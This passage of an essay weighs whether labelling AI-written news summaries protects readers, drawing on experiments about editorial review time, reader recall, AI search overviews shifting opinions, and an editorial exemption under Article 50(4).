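The exemption makes sense because, when an editor has checked a text and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, readers can hold the newspaper to account whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to have a person check machine summaries, which is more useful than a label.

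But the exemption protects readers only to the extent that the review catches errors. In the medical study, doctors took between 10 and 25 minutes to check one summary of about 150 words, together with its links, against a note of about 300 words. A newsroom that adopted AI summaries to save time is unlikely to spend that long on each one. If an editor skims a summary and notices nothing odd, the publisher can leave off the label even though errors may remain. Readers who get used to seeing labels on machine-written text may also assume that a journalist wrote an unlabelled summary.

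### What a label changes

In their second experiment, Karell and colleagues told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the text they read. Labelling the AI summaries made no significant difference to how much people remembered. If anything, those who saw the label remembered slightly more.

This is reassuring for publishers who worry that a label will put readers off a good summary, but readers probably take in the errors in a wrong summary just as well. The experiment measured only what people took in, so it leaves open whether a label would have made them more doubtful. Someone can remember that a summary reported a tax rise in January and still doubt it because a machine wrote the summary.

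In the search experiment, summaries moved opinions even though they appeared under the heading "AI Overview", as Google's do. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI more, and clearly changed attitudes only among those who rated their trust above about 3.4 out of 6. Distrust therefore seems to give some protection against summaries of benefits, but summaries of harms moved attitudes about equally at every level of trust. The researchers also measured trust instead of assigning it, so people who distrusted AI may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

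A label can work through distrust only if it makes people more doubtful of summaries than they already are, and many already distrust them. One participant in the shopping experiment wrote, "I listen to people over AI," and most ranked the summaries below the reviews. Wang and colleagues argue that more warnings may not help people who are already sceptical but don't realise that a summary has influenced them. Their evidence that this happens is inconclusive, but the crash experiment gives their argument some support. People who thought an AI had written the false summary did about as badly as those who thought a person had.

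Labels still have uses. If a label names the company that made the summary, readers who find an error know whom to blame, and the news outlet could lose less trust. Labels also let researchers and regulators find machine-written text and test it. But knowing that a machine wrote a summary doesn't show a reader which sentence is wrong. The links in the medical study gave readers a way to find out, though Article 50(4) doesn't require such links.
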